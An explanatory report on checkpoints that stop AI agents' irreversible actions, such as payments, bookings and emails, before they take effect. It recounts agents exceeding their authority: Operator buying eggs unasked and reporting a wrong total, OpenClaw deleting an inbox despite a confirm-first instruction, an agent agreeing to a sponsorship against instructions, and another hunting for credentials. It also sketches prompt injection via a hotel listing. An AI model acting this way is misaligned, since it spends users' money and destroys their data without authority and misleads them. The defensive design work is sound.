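# Checkpoints before irreversible actions by AI agents

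## What AI agents do that cannot be taken back

AI agents are language models that now make payments and bookings, send messages and change records on people's behalf. Some of these actions cannot be undone. An airline may refund a ticket and a hotel may cancel a booking, but an agent cannot take back an email that a client has read. Designers therefore build checkpoints, which are controls that can stop an action after an agent chooses it and before it takes effect.

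*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script as older software would. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs the user. The model operates under a set of instructions and guardrails called a harness. Its tools are the services it can use, such as email or a calendar, and its environment determines which files, websites and systems it can reach.

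*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share meant for acting on systems.

A consultant might ask her AI agent to book a refundable flight under $600, reserve a hotel and tell her client when she will arrive.

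### How text becomes a purchase

A language model only produces output for other software to read. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the values it needs. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its values.
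3. The application runs the matching code.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model answers the user or makes another call.

For the consultant's flight, the tool call might name a purchasing tool and give a flight number, a passenger and a fare of $580. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The consultant has no ticket until the application passes the request to the airline's reservation system, which charges her card.

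A tool call is a proposal that fully specifies an action, including its target and values, before any system carries it out. The application can discard the proposal and lose only a few seconds. The action takes effect when a service such as a payment processor, reservation system or mail server executes it. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on securing agents, places its control between proposal and execution, on the premise that nobody can withdraw an external effect once execution has produced it.

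The world can also change during the gap. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that the state an agent saw when it planned may differ from the state when its action takes effect, a problem long known in computer security as "time of check to time of use". The $580 fare may have become $640. The paper also mentions a worse possibility, in which the service completes the change but its reply times out. The agent sees no confirmation and tries again, and the consultant ends up with two tickets. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses the term "invalid commit" for an action that takes effect although the current state no longer authorises it, even if the original plan was good.

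### Which parts of the trip she can undo

| Step | What takes effect | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and rooms | Nothing changes outside the agent | There is nothing to undo |
| Buy the flight | The airline charges the card and issues a ticket | A refund, if the fare really was refundable |
| Reserve the hotel | The hotel holds a room and may charge a deposit | Cancellation, if the rate allows it and the deadline has not passed |
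| Tell the client the arrival time | The client reads it and plans around it | A correction |

Refunds, cancellations and corrections are forms of compensation, later actions that offset one that nobody can undo. Some effects of the original action remain. A refund for a flight, for example, may take some days, and by then other flights may cost more.

How fully an agent can compensate for an action can depend on a single value in the tool call. The same purchasing tool buys refundable and nonrefundable fares, so a designer who labels the tool "reversible" will be wrong some of the time. The order of the steps also matters. If the agent writes to the client about a flight before buying it and the purchase then fails, it has already taken the least recoverable step, and the client has been told about a booking that does not exist.

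An agent's messages can cost its user as much as a payment. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a New York Times report, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated by message and, against his instructions, agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. He told the organisers that he could not pay, and they threatened to bar him from the event.

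### What a checkpoint does

A checkpoint evaluates a proposed action before the binding point, the last moment at which anyone can still withhold the action, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person or some other decision-maker. If the checkpoint allows the action, the application passes the call to the executing service. If it blocks the action, the call does not run, and the agent usually receives the reason. If it refers the action, the call waits for a decision. Claude users can choose among the same three options in their settings for a kind of action: always allow it, require approval or block it. For example, someone might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for each invitation it sends.

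*Designing for Doubt* (2026) includes traces of a checkpoint handling the request "Give Sarah a $500 bonus." The agent proposes the payment. A first layer finds that the employee field could refer to two people and that the reason is missing, so it blocks the call and returns an error listing both fields. Once the agent has identified the employee, a second layer searches the conversation for explicit approval, finds none and blocks the call again. In practice, each block sends the agent back to the user with a question.

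After blocking an action, a checkpoint can also have the agent revise its proposal. *JevAct*, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), discards a flagged proposal and has the model try again with feedback, up to a fixed number of times.

Not every tool call needs a checkpoint. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call. A later post on tool labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) suggests that an application might approve a tool automatically if a trusted supplier has marked it as read-only, and ask for confirmation if it is labelled "destructive".

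An instruction to the agent is no substitute for a checkpoint. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The instruction had worked on a small test mailbox but failed on the full one. An instruction in the prompt is just another input to the model, which may lose it or act against it. A checkpoint works only if the tool call cannot reach the executing service without passing through it.

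### What she wants, what she authorised, what the system permits

A checkpoint needs a standard to judge by. The consultant wants a bearable journey that gets her to the meeting on time, though she never said most of that. She authorised only a refundable flight under $600, a hotel, and a message telling one client one fact. The system permits far more, because the agent has her saved card and her open mail account, and it can buy a $2,000 seat as easily as a $580 one.

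What a user has authorised can differ from what she wants. A refundable $590 flight that leaves at five in the morning and has two changes is within what she authorised, but she will hate it. She has not authorised a $610 flight at the perfect hour, even though it may be just what she would choose.

In security engineering, authentication establishes who is making a request, as Surapani and colleagues set out. Authorisation determines whether a particular action is allowed under what the person delegated, and access control enforces that decision. An agent can therefore have a valid login but no authority to make the purchase it is attempting.

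The authority a person gives an agent usually leaves some choices unspecified. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes a shopper who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The shopper has approved a budget, but the agent can still accept a nonrefundable fare, add insurance and split the trip across several charges without asking again. The consultant specified "refundable" but set no limit on the price of the hotel.

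A checkpoint needs a rule for actions the user has neither approved nor forbidden. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post, describes a strict rule for the automated reviewer in the company's coding agent. The reviewer treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it plainly serves the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a body of code) does not authorise the agent to delete them in a batch.

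Merchants may prefer to treat any purchase the system permits as authorized by the customer. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that once a customer lets the retailer's shopping agent act for them, Target's terms treat its purchases as "transactions authorized by you", though the usual return policy still applies. Under terms like these, the customer has to pay for a purchase the system permits even if she didn't intend it. Her narrower instructions protect her only if something enforces them before the order goes through.

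### Why agents take dangerous actions

The first of four causes listed by Anthropic's engineers is overeager behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one case from the company's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. On the consultant's errand, an overeager agent that found no ticket under $600 might buy one for $640 because the meeting looked important. Such actions are hard to spot because they resemble sensible problem-solving.

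An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it may assume a shared resource is a test copy, or write to the wrong client because two clients have the same surname.

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. For example, a hotel listing could contain a hidden instruction to reserve the most expensive suite.

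The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the first half of 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice in its own models. The company's defence in all four cases is to block the action.

In February 2025 an AI agent bought eggs that its user had only asked it to find. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. In his column, which the NZ Herald also ran, he describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to his grocery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler replied that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his phone alerted him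 to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service and bag charges, a priority fee and a tip brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Instacart* entry, though Operator reported $19.68.

Fowler wanted cheap eggs and had authorised only a search, but his saved card let the agent make a purchase. Of the four causes, overeagerness fits best, though an honest mistake is also possible, because the agent could have taken the remark about adding eggs as permission to fill a basket. Nothing in his account points to planted text or to a goal of the agent's own. A checkpoint before the order button could have stopped the purchase whatever the cause, because he had not authorised one.

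OpenAI designed Operator to request confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including purchases. The company told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that the safeguard depended on the model to trigger it. AARP reports that OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT's later agent mode will request permission before making purchases or sending emails, and that it is trained to refuse bank transfers.

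### Older practices, and five answers

The idea of a final checkpoint is much older than AI agents. A database groups related changes into a transaction and can cancel the whole group until it receives a "commit" command. The commit makes the changes permanent, and only a new transaction can offset them. Banks use dual approval for large payments, where one employee enters the payment and the software requires a different employee to release it.

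Neither database rollback nor dual approval fully transfers to AI agents. A database controls every record it might need to restore, but the consultant's trip involves an airline, a hotel and a mail server with no shared way to undo actions. *Cordon* (2026) tries to provide something close to a shared undo by placing a transaction boundary around the agent's entire task. Dual approval is only as reliable as the second employee's attention, and that employee may approve requests without checking them.

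Designers disagree about who or what should decide whether an agent's action goes ahead. Some want a person to approve each binding action, because only the user knows what she meant. Others want her to grant authority in advance, in a mandate whose limits software can enforce without asking her again. Anthropic's auto mode uses a model to judge proposed actions in the person's place. There is also a case for leaving the decision to the service that executes the action, which can check the agent's authority against current facts at the last moment. Some designers would hold back all of a task's actions, such as booking a flight, booking a room and sending a message, until a check has covered the whole task.

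## Finding the point at which an action becomes binding

Whoever decides whether an agent may act has to do so before the action takes effect. Researchers place that moment at different points, and most call it a "commit". Booking the consultant's $580 flight passes through all of these points, usually within a few seconds.

### One flight, several commit points

*PROVISO* puts its commitment point between proposal and execution, when a controller can still compare a proposed ticket purchase with alternatives such as refusing it or buying a different ticket.

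*Cordon* defines the commit as the moment when an effect becomes durable or visible to outsiders and can no longer be rolled back automatically by the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. A file change commits when the runtime moves it from a private copy into the user's real folder. The flight purchase commits when the runtime sends the request to the airline.

An airline can still reject a booking request after receiving it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the commit boundary as the last point at which the system can withhold an effect. For a flight booking, that point is inside the airline's reservation system, just before it issues the ticket. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses "commit" for the database write itself, when it is too late to withhold the ticket.

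*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary much earlier, at the point where a spoken assistant stops treating its interpretation of someone's words as provisional and stores it, plans around it or turns it into an executable request. If the consultant says "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" and the agent is already planning for Tuesday, it has crossed that boundary even though it hasn't contacted an airline.

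Each definition suits what its author wanted to control or measure. Im had 2,160 customer-service conversations to score and needed an event that software could find in every record. *Cordon* is a runtime, which cannot control a request after sending it. Santos-Grueiro wants the service to check the agent's authority, so the boundary comes as late as the service can make it.

The airline may issue the ticket only a second after receiving the request, but the consultant could call off the trip in that second. Her application cannot take the request back, so only the airline can stop the purchase, and only if it learns of her decision and checks before issuing the ticket. A designer who builds only the agent's side should therefore treat sending the request as the binding point, unless the service offers a hold or a check of its own.

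*Cordon* also makes the test depend on time. It represents the constraints in force at time *t* as C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t), where I_t is the user's current intent, A_t is the authority she has given the agent, and P_t is the system's policy. An effect that commits at time *t* is a violation if C_t does not allow it.

### Technically, financially and legally binding

An action can become technically, financially and legally binding at very different times. It is technically binding once no software on the user's side can restore the earlier state, financially binding once the user cannot recover their money without someone else's consent, and legally binding once another party can hold the user to it. For example, a hotel booking may be legally binding as soon as the hotel confirms it, weeks before the user pays.

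A card payment usually starts with authorisation, when the customer's bank approves the charge and sets the amount aside. (This is separate from what the consultant authorised her agent to do.) The merchant can still release the amount at this stage. At capture the merchant claims the money, and at settlement the banks transfer it. The customer can later dispute the charge, but the merchant can contest the dispute and the customer may lose. Capture sometimes follows authorisation within seconds, though hotels often wait until the guest leaves. The agent's designer rarely controls that interval and should not rely on it.

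In *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, Das (2026) proposes placing the control at the "settlement sink", the component that actually posts a payment to a ledger or releases it to a card processor. No payment can bypass the sink. Das argues that permission to capture 40.00 should not allow a capture of 4,000.00, even with a valid signature or login. Once the payment has posted, reversing it is "a business process, not a protocol rollback". The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no official standing.

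A booking can begin with a quote, which changes nothing. A hold then reserves the seat or room for a limited time and lapses automatically. Confirmation creates the booking, and the customer can usually cancel it on the agreed terms until a deadline.

An agent that skips the quote and the hold can end up with a purchase it can't undo. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, and the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is nonrefundable. Two quotes would have revealed the problem before the agent spent anything, and a hold on the flight would have kept the seat while it looked for a cheaper room.

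The consultant's message to her client starts as a draft, and she can still delete it while it waits in an outgoing queue. Once it is sent, she has no reliable way to get it back, though a correction may reach the client before the client opens the original. If the client has already read the message and moved a meeting, a correction does not undo that change.

Researchers classify sent messages differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification as "compensatable" because the agent can send a cancellation afterward. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, marks outgoing mail and payments as unrecoverable. It rejects those calls until every agent earlier in the order has committed its work.

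*CoAgent*'s label is the safer one for placing a checkpoint, because a cancellation message helps only if the reader has not yet acted. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer does not undo what the supplier did in response.

### Contracts and statements made by software

Software can bind its user to a contract that no person has read. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The act predates language models, but it defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include a program that places orders without a person's review.

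The act also lets individuals avoid the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. This exception might help someone who types 100 instead of 10, but it is less clear that it would help the consultant if her own agent chose the wrong fare.

An agreement generally becomes binding when one side accepts the other's offer, and an agent can accept by pressing "buy" or by writing "agreed" in a chat. A tool that only sends messages can therefore create a debt. Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed by message to the 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos, though a court might not have held him to it.

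A statement can also cost a company money without forming a contract. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked a flight that day and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

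Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had a duty to its customer, Moffatt, to take reasonable care to be accurate and did not, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, which was $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

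The decision does not establish that a chatbot can make a contract. Air Canada raised a contractual defence, but it failed because the airline never produced the terms it was relying on. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the case, calls the decision an incremental development of the law on automated tools. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

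The case still matters for finding the binding point. The chatbot changed no reservation, so under Im's definition, the conversation contained no commit. But *Cordon* counts output to a user as an external effect. The answer became costly when Moffatt relied on it to buy a ticket the same day. The airline did not admit to "misleading words" until the following February. A designer who considers only the tools that change records will overlook the effects of a chatbot's answers.

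### A procedure for placing the checkpoint

A designer can start by listing every tool the agent has, including its ability to reply to people, and answering four questions about each one:

1. Who can undo its effect?
2. Until when?
3. At what cost?
4. Who will have seen it by then?

A step fails this test if the user cannot get it undone, or if the deadline for undoing it is likely to pass before she notices a mistake. It also fails if undoing it would cost more than she would accept, or if an outsider may already have acted on it. The checkpoint belongs before the earliest step that fails.

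Whether an action is reversible depends on what the user can do to recover. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) calls reversibility "a declared recovery contract". For example, a user may be able to restore a private file from a saved copy, but restoring an old version of a shared file could erase a colleague's later work.

A designer can sometimes make a step recoverable by having the agent save the necessary information first. In *CoAgent*, each tool has a part that runs before the action and saves whatever a reversal would need. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first copies the database's structure and contents, because it could not be reconstructed without that copy.

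A cancellation deadline helps the user only if she checks what the agent did before the deadline passes. If the consultant reads her agent's report at eight in the morning, she can't use a free cancellation period that ended at midnight.

Tool suppliers seldom provide the answers. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the Model Context Protocol's official registry in July 2026. The protocol's four labels are "read-only", "destructive", "idempotent" (explained below) and "open-world", which means that a tool deals with outside systems. About 26% of the tools had no labels. The "destructive" label applies only to tools that can change things, and just 12.9% of the tools had a usable value for it. Suppliers had declared 3.1% of them destructive. None of the four labels gives a deadline, a fee or the name of anyone who can reverse the action, so the designer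 has to look these up in the airline's fare rules and the hotel's terms.

Suppose the refundable fare for the consultant's trip allows a refund until departure and the hotel allows free cancellation until the day before arrival.

| Step | Who can undo it, and until when | Cost of undoing it | Who will have seen it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and rooms | There is nothing to undo | None | Nobody who will act on it | Passes |
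| Buy a refundable fare | The airline, until departure | Some days without the money, and perhaps a dearer replacement | The airline | Passes |
| Buy a nonrefundable fare | Nobody | The whole fare | The airline | Fails |
| Reserve the hotel | The hotel, until the day before arrival | None | The hotel | Passes |
| Email the client | Nobody, after dispatch | The client's time and some of the consultant's credibility | The client | Fails |

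If the agent buys a refundable fare, the email is the first step that can't be undone. But the same tool can also buy a nonrefundable fare, so the first checkpoint has to come before the purchase, where it can confirm from the airline's data that the fare is refundable and costs less than $600. A designer could prevent nonrefundable purchases by giving the agent a tool that can buy only refundable fares.

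The email needs its own checkpoint, because nobody can confirm the arrival time until the airline has issued the ticket. The agent should also send it last.

An action that passes the test can still be unsafe. *Can You Undo It?* cautions that an action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and treats reversibility as separate from severity and authorisation. A refundable ticket for the wrong day is still a problem for the consultant if she discovers the mistake at the airport.

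### Why one scale of reversibility is not enough

Giving each tool a single grade on a scale from reversible to irreversible would be simpler. Such a grade helps a designer decide what an agent can take back, but it does not cover what happens if the application repeats a call or if two calls arrive in the wrong order. *Task-State Governance* has three grades, and *Can You Undo It?* has five. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also sorts actions into classes and uses them to calculate a "reversibility ratio" for a whole task.

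An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, or f(f(x)) = f(x). Two operations commute if their order makes no difference, or f(g(x)) = g(f(x)). Trofimov and Novikov use an increment and a delete to show that these properties are independent:

- **An increment** adds to a number. Adding 1 and then 5 gives the same total as adding 5 and then 1, so increments commute. But repeating an increment raises the total again, so it is not idempotent.
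- **A delete** removes a record. Deleting the record a second time changes nothing, so a delete is idempotent. But it does not commute with creating the same record. Creating and then deleting leaves nothing, while deleting and then creating leaves a record.

A charge to the consultant's card works like an increment. Two charges can arrive in either order if her credit limit covers both, but repeating one costs her another $580. Cancelling a hotel reservation is more like a delete. Repeating the cancellation does no harm, but if the agent cancels and rebooks under the same reservation number, a cancellation that arrives late would remove the new booking.

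The difference matters most after a timeout, when the application does not know whether the action took effect. It can safely repeat the cancellation if nothing else has changed, but it cannot safely repeat the charge. Trofimov and Novikov show that its other choices are risky too. If it assumes the purchase succeeded, the consultant may have no ticket. If it issues a refund without checking, it may refund a payment that never happened. Waiting does not help unless the service offers a way to check the outcome, such as a status query, or recognises a repeated request as the same purchase.

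Trofimov and Novikov also ask whether an operation has an inverse, when outsiders can see its effect, and whether anyone can control that timing. The remaining property they consider is determinism, meaning that the same call always has the same effect. If another language model runs the hotel-booking tool, a repeated call may reserve a different hotel.

The word "idempotent" can mislead. *Revisable by Design* uses it for actions that do not change the outside world, but it usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Deleting the only copy of a file is idempotent in this usual sense. A designer who reads the protocol's "idempotent" label as "harmless" could let an agent destroy data without a check.

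### Five places for a control

The binding point is the latest moment for a check, but an earlier check may also be useful. *Cordon* surveys existing controls and sorts them into five groups by when they intervene.

| Place | Examples | Information available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planning | Safety training, filters on prompts | Instructions and other text | The actual tool calls and their results |
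| When the application dispatches a tool call | Permission prompts, lists of allowed tools | The tool's name and values | Where the values came from, and which other effects are pending |
| During execution | Sandboxes, which isolate a running program | The program's use of files, system functions and the network | Whether its results should take effect outside the sandbox |
| Before release | Filters on outgoing data | The content about to leave | The content's origin, if the agent has summarised or encoded it |
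| After the effect | Audits, restoring saved files | What the agent actually did | Any chance to stop an effect that has already left |

Early controls can prevent more harm, but they have less evidence to work with. A prompt filter can stop a bad plan before the agent does anything, but the airline's fare isn't available yet. An audit can establish exactly which fare the agent bought, but by then it is too late to prevent the purchase.

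*Cordon* states the limitation formally. If a control receives the same information for an allowed sequence of events as for a forbidden one, it cannot reliably decide whether to let the effect through.

In the consultant's email, the agent proposes to write "I land at 2:10 p.m." It may have taken the time from an issued ticket, or from a search result after the purchase failed. The tool call is identical either way, so a permission check that receives only the call must allow both messages or block both. Making the check stricter will not help. It needs more information, such as a ticket number it can look up.

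### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on the company's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models, appeared irreversible. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one from its context, including the conversation so far. Its example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer.

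Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying calls. Claude also could not distinguish real use from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version of their work. The share of irreversible actions could be quite different for agents that mostly handle travel or customer service.

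The estimate is also a share of calls, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be far higher. If an agent makes 125 calls per task and one of them is an email to a customer, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes one. The consultant's agent might make 30 searches and two bookings before it emails her client. A checkpoint on the email alone would stop one call in 33, but she would face it on every trip.

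## The view that a person should approve each binding action

Of the 33 calls the consultant's agent makes on a trip, only the flight purchase and the email to her client need a checkpoint. Some designers would have the agent ask her to approve both. She knows things she never told the agent, such as that she hates early departures. She would also be the one to lose money on a wrong ticket or apologise to the client for a wrong email. Answering two questions per trip would not take her long.

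Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give five reasons for keeping people in such decisions. Users' requests are too imprecise to judge an action against. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so no model can supply it. A model that guards another model can be manipulated in the same ways. When a user states a decision directly, it doesn't have to be inferred. Finally, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval while the agent was running, and none had a model check actions against the user's intent.

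The point about missing information is the hardest of these to answer. A better model will make fewer mistakes about fares, but it still won't have been told that the consultant promised to be home by Thursday evening. The point about direct statements supports rules set in advance just as well as approvals, and the paper's own example is a rule that confines an agent to one project folder. The product count is weaker evidence because it shows what companies ship, not whether it works. It is also hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model checks actions against what the user has authorised.

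Asking a person for approval only works if it is rare. Wang and colleagues describe how a request to reorganise a login module can make a coding agent produce dozens of approval prompts, one for each file it writes and each command it runs. A developer can undo most of those changes, so a designer could drop these prompts and keep only one, before the new code goes live.

The person whose approval is needed also has to be available. Sebastian Heyneman was asleep when his agent agreed to the sponsorship in Davos. If the agent had needed his approval, the offer would have waited until morning. He might have lost the speaking slot but avoided a demand for 24,000 francs.

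### Building the queue and the approval screen

A designer who takes this view needs a commit surface, which is a component or screen that an action must pass through to take effect. The agent must not be able to bypass it or operate it alone.

The agent's purchasing tool should write a complete proposal to a queue instead of buying anything. The proposal should give the airline, flight number, date, passenger, fare conditions, total price and card. "The cheapest refundable flight on Tuesday" is incomplete because the agent could still choose the flight after the consultant has approved the proposal.

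The workflow then has to pause, perhaps for hours. A program that waits in memory loses the request if the server restarts. A durable pause saves the state of the task so that it can resume from the same point. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the internet infrastructure company's documentation for agent developers, describes a function for this called waitForApproval(), which can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running. For questions that a tool supplier asks the user during a request, the company suggests a different mechanism, with a typical wait of minutes.

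In Cloudflare's example, an employee submits an expense claim. The workflow checks that the amount is above zero, then reports that the claim is pending and waits up to seven days for a decision. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the claim to a manager after 24 hours. If nobody answers before the deadline, the code raises an error and the payment step never runs, which has the same effect as a refusal. An airline fare needs a much shorter deadline, one that expires before the airline's quote or hold does.

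The consultant next sees the exact target and values. The screen should take them from the stored proposal, not the agent's description of it, because the agent may describe one flight and propose another. For the email, she needs the recipient's full address and the whole text, since two of her clients may share a surname. For the flight, she needs the refund terms from the airline's system, because she may not know whether a fare called "Economy Flex" is refundable.

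Developers can easily get the approval screen wrong. Cloudflare's sample code for a list of pending claims sets the amount field to 0, with a comment that the real figure would come from the workflow's data. A developer who copied this placeholder unchanged would ask a manager to approve an expense shown as $0.

The consultant's approval should cover only the proposal she saw. A developer can ensure this by storing a hash of the proposal with her approval. The hash is a short code that changes if any value in the proposal changes. If the agent later raises the fare from $580 to $640, the codes no longer match and she has to decide again. In Cloudflare's sample, the approval applies to one numbered workflow and records a name and a time. But the caller supplies the name, so a developer must add a check that the approval comes from the consultant and not from her agent.

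The approval also needs an expiry time, because the facts behind it can change after she gives it. A limit on how long the workflow waits for her answer does not stop it from acting on an old approval. If she promptly approves a flight at noon and the purchase runs at six, the approval is six hours old.

Finally, a separate process carries out the purchase. It reads the approved proposal from the queue, marks the approval as used and sends the request to the airline. This process holds the card details and airline login, which the agent does not have. The agent then receives the result so it can put the confirmed arrival time in its draft to the client.

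None of this helps if the agent has another route to the airline. If it controls a browser where the consultant has saved her card, it can buy the ticket there without going through the queue. Geoffrey Fowler's agent had that kind of access when it bought the eggs.

### A bank payment that the agent could not confirm

*What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026), by the payments company GoCardless, describes a working version of this design. The company began with an experiment at an internal hackathon, where an agent set up a Direct Debit (a British arrangement that lets an organisation collect money from a payer's bank account) and took a payment. Someone still had to paste in technical identifiers, and the check on who had authorised the payment was minimal. A few months later, the company used a revised version to process a live donation to the charity Trussell,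 in a testing programme run by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority.

A donor chats with an agent on a website. When the donor is ready to give, the agent opens a form inside the chat window. GoCardless hosts the form, and the model cannot see what the donor types into it. The donor enters a name, an address and an account number, and confirms. The donor also approves any one-off payment in their own banking app. GoCardless's systems then check that the payment was set up correctly, and the agent tells the donor the result.

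The agent receives only status updates, such as "payer confirmed". Two tokens, which are secret codes that software presents to prove its authority, keep the business and the donor apart:

- **The access token** shows which business is connecting to GoCardless. The business stores it and never includes it in the text that the model receives.
- **The session token** covers one donor's session and lasts a short time. GoCardless issues it to the hosted form and not to the agent.

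If either token is missing or invalid, the process stops with an error. An agent acting on a hidden instruction can open the form, but it cannot complete it for the donor because it lacks the donor's details and the session token.

GoCardless considered giving businesses a code package to run on their own servers, but that would have made each business responsible for securing the session. It also kept these tools on a different server from the ones that businesses use to manage their own payment data, which limits the damage a prompt injection could do.

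The company cannot see which model a business uses, and the same instructions may produce different behaviour in different models. It therefore gives the agent written instructions but does not rely on them for anything that must always happen. The company sets the donation amount before the conversation starts, collects the donor's details only through the form, and checks the outcome in its own systems instead of relying on the agent's report.

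GoCardless asked its employees to break the demonstration, and they held almost 400 conversations with it. They typed nonsense, invented emergencies and impersonated colleagues to get confidential information. The company says the agent declined or returned to donations every time. These attempts tested the agent's conversation more than the approval step. The company does not report whether donors would notice a wrong amount or payee on the form, and nobody outside GoCardless has published a test of it.

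The donation was also an easier case than the consultant's flight because it had one payee and an amount that the agent could not change, whereas her agent has to choose among airlines and prices. A donor who sets up a monthly Direct Debit confirms once, and later collections need no further confirmation. The form requires a screen, so the design does not work on voice-only channels, where businesses can send the payer a payment link instead.

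### What approval prompts show people

Most agents give people less information than GoCardless's form does. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent products and found six ways of presenting a proposed action.

| What the person sees | Examples |
|---|---|
| "Allow this action?" with no context | ChatGPT Actions, and Manus by default |
| The raw command or tool call | Claude Code by default |
| The command with an explanation of the risk | Google's Gemini CLI, when the agent requests wider permissions |
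| The exact changes to a file | Claude Code when it edits files, and Devin's code reviews |
| A summary of the plan | Devin |
| A summary that opens to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

Some approval prompts preview the exact changes to a file or summarize a whole plan, but most concern a single command and show it as one line of text. A programmer may be able to judge that line, but the consultant could not judge a tool call with a three-letter fare code in it.

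The most common approval prompt lets people allow or deny the action and save their answer for later. Each "always allow" widens what the agent may do without asking, and only two of the products, Cursor and OpenClaw, let people narrow it again. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets people edit a proposal before they approve it. With that option, the consultant could correct the arrival time in the email without asking the agent for another draft.

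Wang and colleagues relied on public documentation, and many of the products are coding tools, so their survey provides little evidence about how travel or shopping agents present a purchase. They also examined what prompts contain but not how people read them.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

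About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This supports requiring approval only for binding actions, because people say they save their attention for requests that could do damage. But the respondents were volunteers who use coding agents and were describing their own behaviour, and people also approve actions they should have refused.

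Interviewees considered whether they could undo an action, as well as its type. One was wary of deletions and kept backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how an action can be rolled back, and that requests with permanent effects should carry a stronger warning or require further confirmation. The consultant's screen could show a line such as "refundable until departure" beside the price.

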